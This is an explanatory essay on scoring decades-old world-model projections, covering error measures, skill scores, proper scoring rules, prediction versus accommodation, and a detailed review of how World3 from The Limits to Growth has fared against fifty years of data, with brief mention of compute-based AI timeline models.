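# Scoring long-range world models decades later, and what the record means for compute-based AI projections

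## What long-range models claim and how to score them

A long-range world model is a set of equations that projects a global quantity, such as population, average temperature or energy use, several decades ahead. Researchers have run such models on computers since the 1960s, and many of the years they projected have now passed. Anyone who can find the original publication and a reliable data series can compare the projection with what happened. Meteorologists call this comparison forecast verification, and hydrologists who do it for groundwater models call it a post-audit.

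Comparing a forecast with the outcome is nearly trivial for tomorrow's weather. It takes more care for a thirty-year-old projection, because the result depended on assumptions about things the modeller did not try to predict, and because "accurate" means little until someone chooses a standard.

### Five families of models

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens for the Club of Rome, an international association of scientists, officials and business people. The model treats the world as a single region and links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops. For instance, industrial growth raises food output but also uses up the richest ores, and extracting poorer ones diverts capital from factories. Each run covers 1900 to 2100. *The Limits to Growth*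 presents a series of runs under different assumptions and attaches no probabilities to them.

Climate models calculate how the Earth's temperature responds to a forcing, which is a change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, airborne particles, the sun or volcanoes. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) dates the first projections of temperature through time to the early 1970s. These came from energy balance models, which do little more than track the heat entering and leaving the planet. General circulation models, which simulate the movement of the atmosphere and, in later versions, the ocean, produced their first such projections in the late 1980s. Since 1990, the best-known projections have appeared in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses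 climate research.

Demographers have the longest record, with some United Nations projections dating from the 1950s. They start with an estimate of a country's population by age and sex, then apply assumed rates of birth, death and migration to project it forward a few years at a time. They add up the countries to get the world total. The UN revises its figures regularly, and each dated release is an edition, so a single target year such as 2000 has many projections, made different numbers of years in advance.

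Energy outlooks also come in editions. The International Energy Agency publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, and the US Energy Information Administration publishes the *Annual Energy Outlook*. Both agencies start with assumptions about economic growth, fuel prices and policy, then project how much coal, oil, gas and electricity people will use and where it will come from. The main case in the American outlook has usually assumed that existing laws will stay the same, though they rarely do for decades.

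Compute-based AI models are much younger, and their record so far is six years long. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known one, the biological anchors report, in 2020. These models count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system. They assume a compute threshold, which is the amount needed to train AI of some stated ability, and estimate the year when a developer could pay for that much. Programmers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, a trend called algorithmic progress, so the models use effective compute, which is actual operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. Cotra drew her thresholds from biology, for example from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Her colleague Tom Davidson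 published a successor in 2023 in which AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. Such thresholds are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A projection states what will happen if a model's stated inputs hold. A forecast states what will happen either unconditionally or under conditions the forecaster judges likely. If emissions fall and warming slows, this refutes the forecast "The world will warm by 0.2 degrees a decade" but not the projection "If emissions grow by 2 percent a year, the world will warm by 0.2 degrees a decade". According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary for users of its climate data, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". The World Bank's climate glossary distinguishes the two because projections rest on social, economic and technical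 assumptions that may or may not come true.

Inputs are quantities the modeller supplies from outside the model, such as future emissions or spending on chips. The structure is the set of equations that turns those inputs into results. A scenario is one coherent set of inputs, which the modeller runs through the structure to get one possible future. The IPCC's *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary of its sixth synthesis report, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on consistent assumptions about driving forces, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

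The boundary between inputs and structure differs from model to model. Birth rates are an input to a UN population projection, whereas World3 calculates them from income, health and other quantities inside the model. This makes World3 more ambitious but also easier to fault, because it has few outside inputs that could explain a wrong projection.

Most modellers publish several scenarios, so a scorer has to choose which to mark. The obvious choice is the one the modeller thought most plausible. James Hansen of NASA called the middle of the three emissions scenarios in his 1988 paper perhaps the most plausible. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argued in a comment below Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Hansen's preference was irrelevant and that the fair test was whichever scenario had turned out closest to reality. Pielke's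 approach tests mainly the equations, while marking the favoured scenario also tests the modeller's judgement about emissions. His approach also makes it easier for a modeller who published a wide range of scenarios to score well.

Even the nearest scenario seldom matches the actual inputs closely. An input-corrected comparison adjusts for the difference. The scorer either reruns the old model with the inputs that occurred, or calculates the model's change in output per unit of input and compares it with the same ratio in the world. Hausfather and colleagues compared ratios, arguing that climate modellers shouldn't be expected to foresee emissions, which depend on human behaviour and technology. The correction can also expose errors that cancelled each other. Schmidt, a co-author of that paper, mentions a 1970 projection that got temperature nearly right because it overestimated the climate's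 sensitivity and underestimated the forcing.

The correction is imperfect because scientists know the actual forcing only roughly, and because a simple ratio works badly when the inputs follow a path very unlike the real one. It also doesn't help everyone who uses a projection. An engineer who built a sea wall based on an old projection needed the temperature to be right, regardless of whether any error came from the equations or the emissions. A full evaluation therefore reports both the raw error and the corrected one.

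### The scoring procedure

The scorer first establishes what the modeller published and when. Later summaries tend to round numbers, drop conditions and focus on the most striking scenario, so the scorer goes back to the original document and, where it has only a graph, reads the values off the curve. The publication date matters because the modeller could have known about anything that happened before it.

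The scorer also needs a rule for which projections to include, and should set it before seeing how accurate they were. Otherwise the sample fills with famous successes or failures. For the years before the IPCC reports, Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers that gave both future carbon dioxide concentrations and global temperature for at least two points in time. Eleven papers with 14 projections met the rule. They added the projections from the IPCC's first three reports and scored each one from its publication to the end of 2017, or to the end of the model run if that came sooner. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to distinguish the warming from natural variation.

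The scorer then chooses a variable, a data series and a starting year. If the model and the record define the variable differently, the difference can be mistaken for a model error. For example, climate models report near-surface air temperature, while the observed global record combines air temperature over land with water temperature at sea. Hausfather and colleagues note that model trends in the combined measure are about 7 percent lower than trends in air temperature alone, so a direct comparison makes the models look slightly too warm. They used five observational series because research groups differ over how to fill gaps in the record.

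Estimates of past values can change after a projection is made. *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2000 report on population forecasting, counts 17 changes to the UN's estimate of the world's population in 1950 in yearbooks from 1951 to 1996. If a demographer starts with a population 3 percent too high and then gets the growth rate exactly right, the final figure is still 3 percent too high. That projection fails if it is scored on the population level, but is perfect if it is scored on growth since the starting year. Either choice is defensible if the scorer states it.

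In a noisy series, one unusual starting year can skew the whole comparison, so evaluators usually align model and data on an average over many years. For Hansen's 1988 projections, Hausfather and colleagues used the average of 1958 to 1987.

The scorer then chooses a baseline, a simple forecast that the model must beat to show skill. The most common baseline is "no change", but "the past trend continues" is usually harder to beat. Weather forecasters use the historical record for the date. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of using past Fourth of July temperatures in Seattle to forecast the next one. The baseline may use only information that was available when the model came out. A trend line fitted with later data is not a valid baseline, because it already reflects the outcomes that the model had to predict.

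With these choices made, the scorer can compute the error. The simplest measure is the percentage error:

percentage error = 100 × (projected − observed) / observed

The UN's 1958 projection of 6.28 billion people for the year 2000 has a percentage error of 3.6 against a later estimate of 6.06 billion, where a positive error means the projection was too high. Positive and negative errors can cancel when averaged over many projections. If one country's figure is 10 percent too high and another's is 10 percent too low, the mean percentage error is zero, while the mean absolute percentage error, which ignores the signs, is 10. The National Research Council reports both averages, calling the signed one bias and treating the unsigned one as a measure of imprecision. Its country averages give every country equal weight, so an error for a small island counts as much as an error for China.

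For a projection with many points in time, scorers often use the root-mean-square error. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root:

root-mean-square error = √[ Σ (projected − observed)² / n ]

where n is the number of points. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 have a mean absolute size of 2, but their root-mean-square error is √6, or about 2.4.

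### Skill and the choice of baseline

None of these measures shows whether an error is large for the problem in hand. Getting next year's world population wrong by 3 percent would be a poor performance, and getting next year's oil price wrong by 3 percent would be a very good one. The skill score deals with this by dividing the model's error by the baseline's:

skill score = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

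A perfect projection scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Gneiting and Raftery give a more general formula, which divides the model's improvement on the reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. When forecasts are scored by their error, a perfect forecast has an error of zero, so their formula reduces to the one above.

The baseline matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a quantity is at 0 when a model is published, and the model projects a rise to 15 by a later year. If the actual figure that year is 10, the model's error is 5.

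| Baseline forecast | Value | Baseline's error | Model's error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Past trend continues | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 − 5/2 = −1.5 |

Both rows have the same projection and outcome. The model's error is half that of "no change" but far larger than that of a straight-line trend. Any projection between 0 and 20 would have beaten "no change", but only one between 8 and 12 would have beaten the trend. The score has a maximum of 1 and no minimum, so a respectable model can score very low if the baseline happens to land almost exactly on the outcome.

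When there are several points to average, the choice of error measure can also change whether a model beats the baseline. Suppose a model is exactly right twice and then misses by 6, while the baseline misses by 3 every time. The model has a lower mean absolute error (2 against 3, for a skill of 0.33) but a higher root-mean-square error (3.46 against 3, for a skill of −0.15). A planner who can absorb small errors but not a large one should prefer root-mean-square error.

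Hausfather and colleagues used "no change" as their baseline. This was hard to beat for the models of 1970, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for some decades, and a trend line would have predicted more cooling. It was easier to beat for models from the 1990s, when the warming was already visible. Skill scores from different fields therefore can't be ranked against each other. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, since some things are easier to predict than others. Skill scores reduce this problem, but a score of 0.7 against "no change" still doesn't mean the same thing as 0.7 against a good trend line.

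### Ranges and coverage

Some publishers give a range as well as a central figure, and state the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that did fall inside, which can be compared with the stated probability. If a publisher has issued 20 ranges at 90 percent probability, about 18 should contain the outcome. If only 12 do, that suggests overconfidence.

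A high scenario and a low scenario form a range in this sense only if their author gave a probability that the outcome would fall between them. Without that probability, a scorer can still record whether the outcome fell between the two, but can't judge whether outcomes did so as often as they should have.

Small samples also make a forecaster's ranges hard to judge. Even if the 90 percent ranges are exactly right, three or more of ten independent outcomes will fall outside them about 7 percent of the time. Long-range projections offer few independent outcomes. Ten consecutive years from one population projection are closer to one test than to ten, because a wrong birth rate in the first year affects all the later years.

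Forecasters can also achieve coverage just by giving very wide ranges. A range from zero to a trillion will contain next century's world population, but it is too wide to be useful for planning. Gneiting and Raftery therefore distinguish calibration, the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, from sharpness, how concentrated the forecasts are. A good forecaster makes forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

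### Scoring probabilities

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often spread probability over many possible years, and a single error figure discards most of that information. A scoring rule grades the whole set of probabilities. The logarithmic score is the simplest to state. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.4 scores ln 0.4, or −0.92, and one who gave it 0.1 scores −2.30. The difference, 1.39, is ln 4, because the first forecaster gave the outcome four times the probability. A forecaster who gave it zero probability scores minus infinity.

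The rule is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q and states p instead. The expected score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected log score with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is zero only when p equals q, which is where the expected score is highest. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and states 0.7 can expect −0.61. Exaggerating to 0.95 lowers the expected score to −0.93, because the penalty is much larger if the event doesn't happen. A linear rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome without taking the logarithm, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, the honest 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a claim of certainty scores 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery cite the linear score as an example of an intuitive but improper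 rule.

Published logarithmic scores need careful reading because the sign convention varies by author. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that some authors define scores so that higher is better, while most recent work reverses the sign so that lower is better. It also lists Metaculus, a public forecasting website, among the users of logarithmic scores.

The logarithmic score gives no credit for a near miss. If a forecaster puts nearly all the probability on 2039 and the event comes in 2040, the forecast scores as badly as if it had favored 1990. Atmospheric scientists have argued for scoring rules that are sensitive to distance, and Gneiting and Raftery describe one, the continuous ranked probability score. It takes the forecast probability that the outcome will lie at or below each possible value, compares that with what happened, and adds up the squared gaps. For a single-number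 forecast, this equals the ordinary absolute error, so an old one-line projection can be compared with a modern set of probabilities.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which divide by a baseline score, are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. A forecaster can therefore gain a little by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe. For one common skill score, this advantage shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it remains a concern when there are only a handful.

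### Why fitting the past counts for less

Modellers nearly always show that their model reproduces history. This is some evidence for the model, but it is weaker than success with data that came later, mainly because of overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable constants can pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, whatever process produced them. Real data contain measurement error and chance variation, so a curve that hits every point also fits accidents that later data will not repeat. Hausfather and colleagues make a milder version of this point about climate models, noting that scientists do not always keep their simulations of the past separate from the tuning of the model, but cannot tune a model to observations made after its publication.

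Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, cite a review of five post-audits of groundwater models. None of the five models predicted the future accurately, even though hydrologists had matched them to past measurements. Some used equations that misdescribed the system, some failed because the system changed in ways the modellers had not foreseen, and several relied on records too short to show the full range of natural conditions.

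Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether it matters in itself that a prediction came before the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's hundredth guess more, because 99 correct predictions suggest some reliable method.

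John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes objected more carefully that a hypothesis proposed before the data are seen usually has other grounds, and that these grounds support it regardless of when it was proposed. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the stronger view that data can never support a hypothesis built to fit them. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and uses the draws to estimate the share of black tickets, the draws strongly support that estimate even though it was built from them.

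The urn example works because there is only one number to estimate and the method of drawing is known. Hitchcock and Sober propose in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting known data is a defective method only when nothing in the procedure guards against overfitting. A climate model with a few constants, most of which physicists have measured separately, is fairly similar to the urn. A model of the whole world economy is much less like it, because modelers chose its dozens of relationships while looking at the same seventy years of history it is fitted to, so its fit to that history should count for less.

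Later data can also be too easy a test. Deborah Mayo, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. A 1970 projection that the world's population would be larger in 2000 passed its test, but nearly every rival projection would have passed too. Scoring projections against a demanding baseline is a practical way to make the test more severe.

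### The objection that nobody can verify such models

Oreskes and colleagues go further, arguing that a model can be verified, in the strict sense of being shown to be true, only in a closed system, one whose terms determine everything that matters. The Earth is not a closed system, unlike a proof in logic. Their example is a person who plans to stay home and write if it rains, but goes out in the rain because of a death in the family. The plan was sincere but didn't account for a death, and no list of exceptions would have been complete.

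Models of nature are open, in that modellers know the inputs only in part, measure at one scale and calculate at another, and rely on observations that themselves contain inferences. When a model fails a test, it is often hard to tell whether the fault lies in its central idea or in a supporting assumption. A pass is in one respect harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel without anyone noticing. Concluding from a good match that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who stays home whenever it rains may also be home on a dry day, so finding them there doesn't show that it is raining.

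They also reject the common safeguard of tuning a model on one half of the data and "verifying" it on the other. They write that, in practice, testing on the second half nearly always leads to more tuning, so that half becomes part of the fitting. They think models are useful mainly as guides to further study, and best for challenging what people already believe.

A scorer can accept nearly all of this. The same paper allows that observations can confirm a model by degrees, that many and varied successes make its underlying conception more likely to be sound, and that one can legitimately discuss its performance relative to the data, other models and prior expectations. A skill score is a relative judgement of this kind. It ranks a model against a stated rival over a stated period, but does not establish whether the model's equations are true. Input-corrected comparisons partly address the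 worry about cancelling errors, since they can reveal a cancellation that the raw result hides, at least where someone has measured the actual inputs.

The objection still applies in full to conditions that no data yet cover. A model can track a quantity closely through decades of growth and still be wrong about where the growth stops. Existing data cannot show whether a World3 run has the right date for a future decline, or whether a compute threshold that no developer has reached is close to the assumed figure.

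## World3: comparing several scenarios with fifty years of data

In World3, the world economy grows through the twentieth century and, in most scenarios, declines during the twenty-first. Researchers have compared World3 almost entirely with data from the period of growth. The main dispute about the model is how much a good match during growth supports the projected decline.

### How growth turns into decline

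World3 is a system dynamics model, a type that Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created in the 1950s. It consists of stocks, such as people or factories, and flows, such as births or investment, that fill or drain them. The computer works out the flows from the current stocks, updates the stocks and repeats. Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, describe its five sectors:

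- Population has four age groups. Life expectancy falls when food or health services are scarce or pollution is high.
- Capital produces industrial output, which goes to farming, services, new factories or consumption.
- Agriculture turns land and industrial inputs into food. New land gets more expensive to develop as the unused area shrinks.
- Non-renewable resources form a single stock of all minerals and fuels, which costs more to extract as it runs down.
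- Persistent pollution comes from industry and farming, harms health and soil, and breaks down more slowly as it builds up.

Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the output needed to build factories. Deaths, wear on machinery, soil erosion, pollution damage and resource depletion counteract this growth.

Delays let the system overshoot its limits. In the simplest kind of delay, a signal d follows the true quantity x according to

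dd/dt = (x − d) / τ

where τ is the length of the delay. If x grows at a steady rate g, the signal settles at x / (1 + gτ). With a delay of 20 years, World3's usual setting for persistent pollution, and growth of 4 percent a year, the signal shows only 1/1.8, or 56 percent, of the current level. By the time people react to the damage, much more is already on its way.

In the standard run, the first serious limit is the resource stock. *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) reports that extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the original resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter of the resources remain. Industry no longer has enough capital to replace worn-out machines, so industrial output per person falls. Food per person also falls, because farms receive fewer industrial inputs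 and pollution damages their land. Health services shrink, the death rate rises and eventually the population declines. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) puts the start of the sharp fall in industrial output per person at about 2015, the start of the rise in the death rate at about 2020, and the start of a population decline of half a billion people a decade at about 2030.

A larger initial stock of resources postpones the decline by less than one might expect. If resource use grows at rate g, cumulative use grows at about the same rate, so doubling the stock delays the point at which any given fraction is used up by about ln 2 / g years, or about 17 years at 4 percent annual growth.

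### The four scenarios

*The Limits to Growth* presented 12 scenarios, and the later checks use four of them. The modellers recalibrated World3 in 1992 and revised it again in 2004 as World3-03, so a scenario with the same name can differ between versions.

- Business as usual (BAU), the standard run of 1972, keeps relationships as they were between 1900 and 1970. It ends in collapse, meaning a steep decline, because resources run short.
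- BAU2 doubles the resources. Industry grows for about 20 years longer, and then pollution causes the collapse.
- Comprehensive technology (CT) adds technical solutions. The 1972 version has practically unlimited resources, recycles 75 percent of materials, cuts pollution generation to a quarter of its 1970 level and doubles crop yields, which delays collapse until late in the century. In the 2004 version, new technology is expensive and takes 20 years to spread, and its costs lead to a moderate decline.
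- Stabilized world (SW) combines technology with social change, including two-child families and limits on industrial output. Population and living standards level off without a collapse.

The 1972 book describes its graphs as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". Its main conclusion, as quoted in Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, was bolder. If trends continued unchanged, the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. This is still a projection because it depends on trends continuing, but many readers understandably took it as a forecast.

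### Turner's comparisons, 2008 to 2014

Graham Turner, a physicist then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared BAU, CT and SW from the 1972 model with data for 1970 to 2000. He compared population, births and deaths directly. For the other variables he used measurable proxies: food energy per person, the UN's index of industrial production, electricity use and literacy for services, carbon dioxide for pollution, and energy reserves for resources. He scaled most series to match the model in 1970, so he was testing the change since then.

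He measured the percentage gap in value in 2000, the percentage gap in the rate of change, and the normalized root-mean-square error, which is the root-mean-square error divided by the average of the observed data. He judged gaps of up to 20 percent in value and 50 percent in rate of change to be within the uncertainty of the data and the model. He found the following gaps in value, which are positive where the model was too high.

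| Variable in 2000 | BAU | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |

BAU fitted best overall, with a normalized error under 20 percent for everything except the death rate. Its population total was right partly because the birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled. Its rates of change were worse, with the modelled resource stock, for instance, shrinking 80 to 415 percent faster than Turner estimated the real one was.

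Turner compared BAU with two weak alternatives, CT and SW. Both assume drastic changes after 1970 that didn't happen, so their poor scores mainly show that nobody carried out those policies. Turner acknowledges that his comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model. He left out the doubled-resources scenario, which was a more serious alternative because it requires no change in policy.

In a 2012 paper, Turner extended most of the series to 2010, and he expanded on that work in 2014. He again found that BAU fitted best, although his data on industrial output stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis. He did not recalculate the error statistics because he expected only minor changes.

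In 2014 he also checked one of the model's equations. The energy return on investment is the energy a fuel yields divided by the energy used to obtain it. If extraction machinery uses about as much energy per unit of capital as other machinery, then extraction's share of capital is roughly one divided by this return. Recent estimates of 10 to 20 for oil imply a share of 5 to 10 percent, in line with World3 at the point where half the resource is gone. This is better evidence than another matching curve because it tests part of the model's structure directly. However, it tests the flat part of the curve for extraction's share of capital, and the collapse comes from the steep part that follows.

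### Herrington's comparison

The most detailed check began as a master's thesis, Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*. The journal version, *Update to limits to growth*, appeared in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. She compared BAU, BAU2, CT and SW from World3-03 with data available in 2019, and added two variables from the 2004 model, human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of human demand on nature. She used Turner's measures and limits. The value difference is the percentage error in the latest year. For the rate of change, in a series ending in 2015, the formula is:

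rate-of-change difference = (Δmodel − Δdata) / Δdata

where Δ is the change from 2010 to 2015. The table gives some of her results in percent, with the value difference first and the rate-of-change difference second. The last row counts how often each scenario was the closest fit across all ten variables, including ties.

| Variable | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 / −42 | −5 / −28 | −5 / −25 | −11 / −52 |
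| Birth rate | −18 / 118 | −12 / 41 | −12 / 43 | −24 / −50 |
| Death rate | 12 / −109 | 5 / −105 | 3 / −104 | 9 / −107 |
| Food per person | −13 / −230 | −12 / −213 | −11 / −162 | −8 / −173 |
| Human welfare | −3 / −125 | −1 / −66 | 0 / −42 | 0 / −70 |
| Ecological footprint | 15 / 593 | 19 / 940 | 18 / 841 | 13 / 247 |
| Times closest | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

CT and BAU2 scored highest, but the size of their narrow lead depended on a judgement call. For industrial output, Branderhorst counted both as closest even though their rate-of-change differences, 62 and 64 percent, exceeded her 50 percent limit. Without that exception, CT would have been counted as closest 6 times, BAU2 5 times and BAU still 4 times.

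The model's values fit the data far better than its rates of change did. A rate-of-change difference of −100 percent means the model was flat while the data moved, and anything lower means they moved in opposite directions. In all four scenarios, the modeled death rate had begun to rise while the real one was still falling, and modeled food per person was falling while the real supply was rising. The food result is less certain because the data ended in 2013 but were compared with model values for 2015. Still, these reversals are the first signs of the decline that distinguishes World3 from a simple growth model, and they had not appeared in the data.

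She also repeated the exercise with the 1972 model. In Turner's last comparison, BAU had been the closest fit six times and CT three times. With the newer data, BAU was the closest fit three times and CT four times.

### Refitting the model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues searched for the settings that make World3-03 best match the last 50 years. Starting from BAU2, their program varied 35 parameters one at a time, kept whichever change reduced the total error most, and repeated this until the improvements became negligible. The weighted normalized error fell to 0.272, compared with 0.332 for BAU and 0.347 for BAU2. The new run resembles BAU, with somewhat larger resources and a collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030.

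Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The share of potential workers in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The error for human welfare also doubled, from 0.089 to 0.178. These are signs of overfitting, since the fitting procedure allowed impossible values if they brought the curves closer together.

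The data also did little to establish how large the resource stock should be. When Nebel and colleagues started with BAU's stock, the procedure stayed near that value, and when they started with twice as much, it stopped between the two. Yet the size of this stock largely determines when the decline begins in World3 and whether resources or pollution cause it.

Costa-Alves and colleagues ran a larger calibration in June 2026, adjusting 54 constants to match 22 series from 1960 to 2020. The model matched the 14 population series to within 5 or 6 percent, but it missed the levelling-off of farmland and the rapid growth of output after 2000. They attribute the output error to the lack of productivity growth in the model's equations. Searches from 15 starting points found several distinct solutions. The best had an error of 0.803, while a search from the BAU settings reached 0.826, so quite different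 sets of constants can fit the same history almost equally well.

### Would a plain trend have done as well?

None of these researchers calculated a skill score against a simple baseline. Turner notes that his series follow smooth curves, roughly second-degree polynomials, which three numbers are enough to define. Many models could therefore fit the data closely, including some with no limits to growth.

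Population is easy to test. The UN's figures are roughly 3.02 billion for 1960, 3.70 for 1970 and 6.06 for 2000 in the data of Turner's time, and 4.46 for 1980, 5.33 for 1990 and 7.79 for 2020 in those of Branderhorst's. Extending the previous decade's growth for 30 years, either as a straight line or as a constant percentage, gives these errors:

| Period | World3 | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
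|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2000 | 0% (BAU, 1972) | −5% | +12% |
| 1990 to 2020 | −5% (BAU2 and CT, 2004) | +2% | +17% |

The 1972 model was more accurate than both trends, which is a real success, even if it was partly due to cancelling errors. The 2004 model, World3-03, was less accurate than the straight line. That comparison slightly favours the line because it starts from the correct figure for 1990, but World3-03 also had an advantage because it was published 14 years into the period.

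The results for food are less encouraging. Nebel and colleagues scored food per person by its yearly growth rate. On their measure, a forecast of no growth would score 1 if real growth were perfectly steady and somewhat more if it varied. BAU scored 1.06 and the recalibrated model 1.11, so neither was clearly better than a forecast of no growth.

Turner argues that the fit means more than this, because World3's sectors are so closely linked that a serious flaw in one would spread and cause mismatches in the others. But his own results include a death rate 40 percent too high alongside an almost perfect population total, so the links can also hide errors.

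### Disputed proxies

The weakest data are for pollution and resources, the two things that cause collapse in World3. The pollution variable in World3-03 was 59 percent higher than Branderhorst's carbon dioxide series and 20 percent lower than her series for discarded plastic, so the model's score depends on which series is used. Costa-Alves and colleagues consider carbon dioxide a poor match because World3's pollution represents long-lasting toxic chemicals and the model has no carbon cycle. The damage is also on a different scale, since pollution in the 1972 model has to reach 40 times its 1970 level to shorten average life expectancy by 10 percent.

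For resources, Turner assumed that minerals would never run short and estimated the original stock of energy at between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules. On those estimates, between 76 and 91 percent remained in 2000. That range is wide enough to be consistent with both CT and SW, and BAU was about 5 percent below its lower end. By the formula above, a stock 2.5 times as large delays scarcity by about 23 years if use grows at 4 percent a year. Branderhorst's resource test cannot distinguish BAU from BAU2 either. She set both stocks to 1 in 1900 and reports the same curve for each, which is puzzling because the same extraction should leave a larger fraction of a stock twice the size.

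### The early critics and the replies

Some early criticism was wrong. In a 1972 review in the *New York Times*, the economists Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross said the book had predicted that many resources would run out by about 1990. Others turned this into a claim that the book had wrongly predicted collapse by 2000. Turner points out that in every scenario the economy is still growing in 2000.

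Sam Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex raised more substantial objections in *Models of Doom* (1973). They argued that World3 understated human inventiveness and that it could not run backwards in time. Turner replies that a model can run forwards properly without being able to run backwards, which seems right. On technology, Branderhorst answers that even the very optimistic scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* ended in decline. This is only a partial answer, because the 1972 technologies were mostly one-off gains. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, industrial growth of 4 percent a year cancels the cut in 35 years, so decline was close to inevitable under those assumptions. The 2004 version allows technology to keep improving, and its decline is much milder.

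The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected that World3 has no prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and encourage people to use less of it or find substitutes. Turner replies that the modellers based their equations on how economies had actually responded to scarcity, so the effect of prices is already included. That holds for the kinds of scarcity people had experienced by 1970, but it gives little reason to trust the equations under more severe scarcity.

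William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, complained in 1973 that the modellers had not drawn a single relationship from real data. His main target was Forrester's world model, the forerunner of World3. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that they had used data to choose the model's numbers, although they had not fitted the equations statistically. Nordhaus criticized the approach again in 1992, after the second *Limits* book. According to Turner and Branderhorst, he examined equations in isolation and ignored the feedbacks between them.

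The most important objection for scoring came from P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh, who found in 1976 that changing three industrial parameters by 10 percent from 1970 onwards greatly altered World3's results. A Foresight Institute commentary says that such a change removes the collapse altogether. Turner reran the test and found that the change only delays the collapse, which comes after decades of level industrial output per person. He adds that an oversensitive model could not have tracked 40 years of data.

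His rerun answers the claim that collapse disappears. But several decades of steady living standards would matter enormously to anyone using the model to plan, and 10 percent is well within the uncertainty of most of its parameters. The 40-year fit doesn't help much here, because small differences matter less during growth than near a turning point. Defenders mostly accept this and say that World3 shows how the system tends to behave but cannot give dates. If so, a close match to dated data supports the model less than they often suggest.

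### Has the decline been tested?

Branderhorst found that the scenarios she compared separate mainly after 2020. The two that fit best, BAU2 and CT, had barely diverged when her data ended, although BAU2 leads to collapse and CT to a moderate dip. She warned that a few more years of data could change the ranking. A good fit is also less informative when the scenario is chosen afterwards, because the four runs range from collapse to stability and at least one was likely to stay near the data whatever happened. The best-fitting scenario has already changed from BAU to BAU2 and CT.

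The standard run's predictions about timing have not done well so far. Turner suggested in 2014 that the early stages of collapse could arrive within a decade or might already be under way, and that the financial crisis might be a symptom. Industrial output per person kept rising in Branderhorst's data, which for most series ran to between 2016 and 2018. In the last five-year interval, the 1972 BAU run showed only 6 to 13 percent of the actual growth. The world death rate rose in 2020, for the first time since 1964 according to Nebel and colleagues, but that was during the Covid-19 pandemic, which is unrelated to the model's mechanism. The standard run does not show population falling until about 2030.

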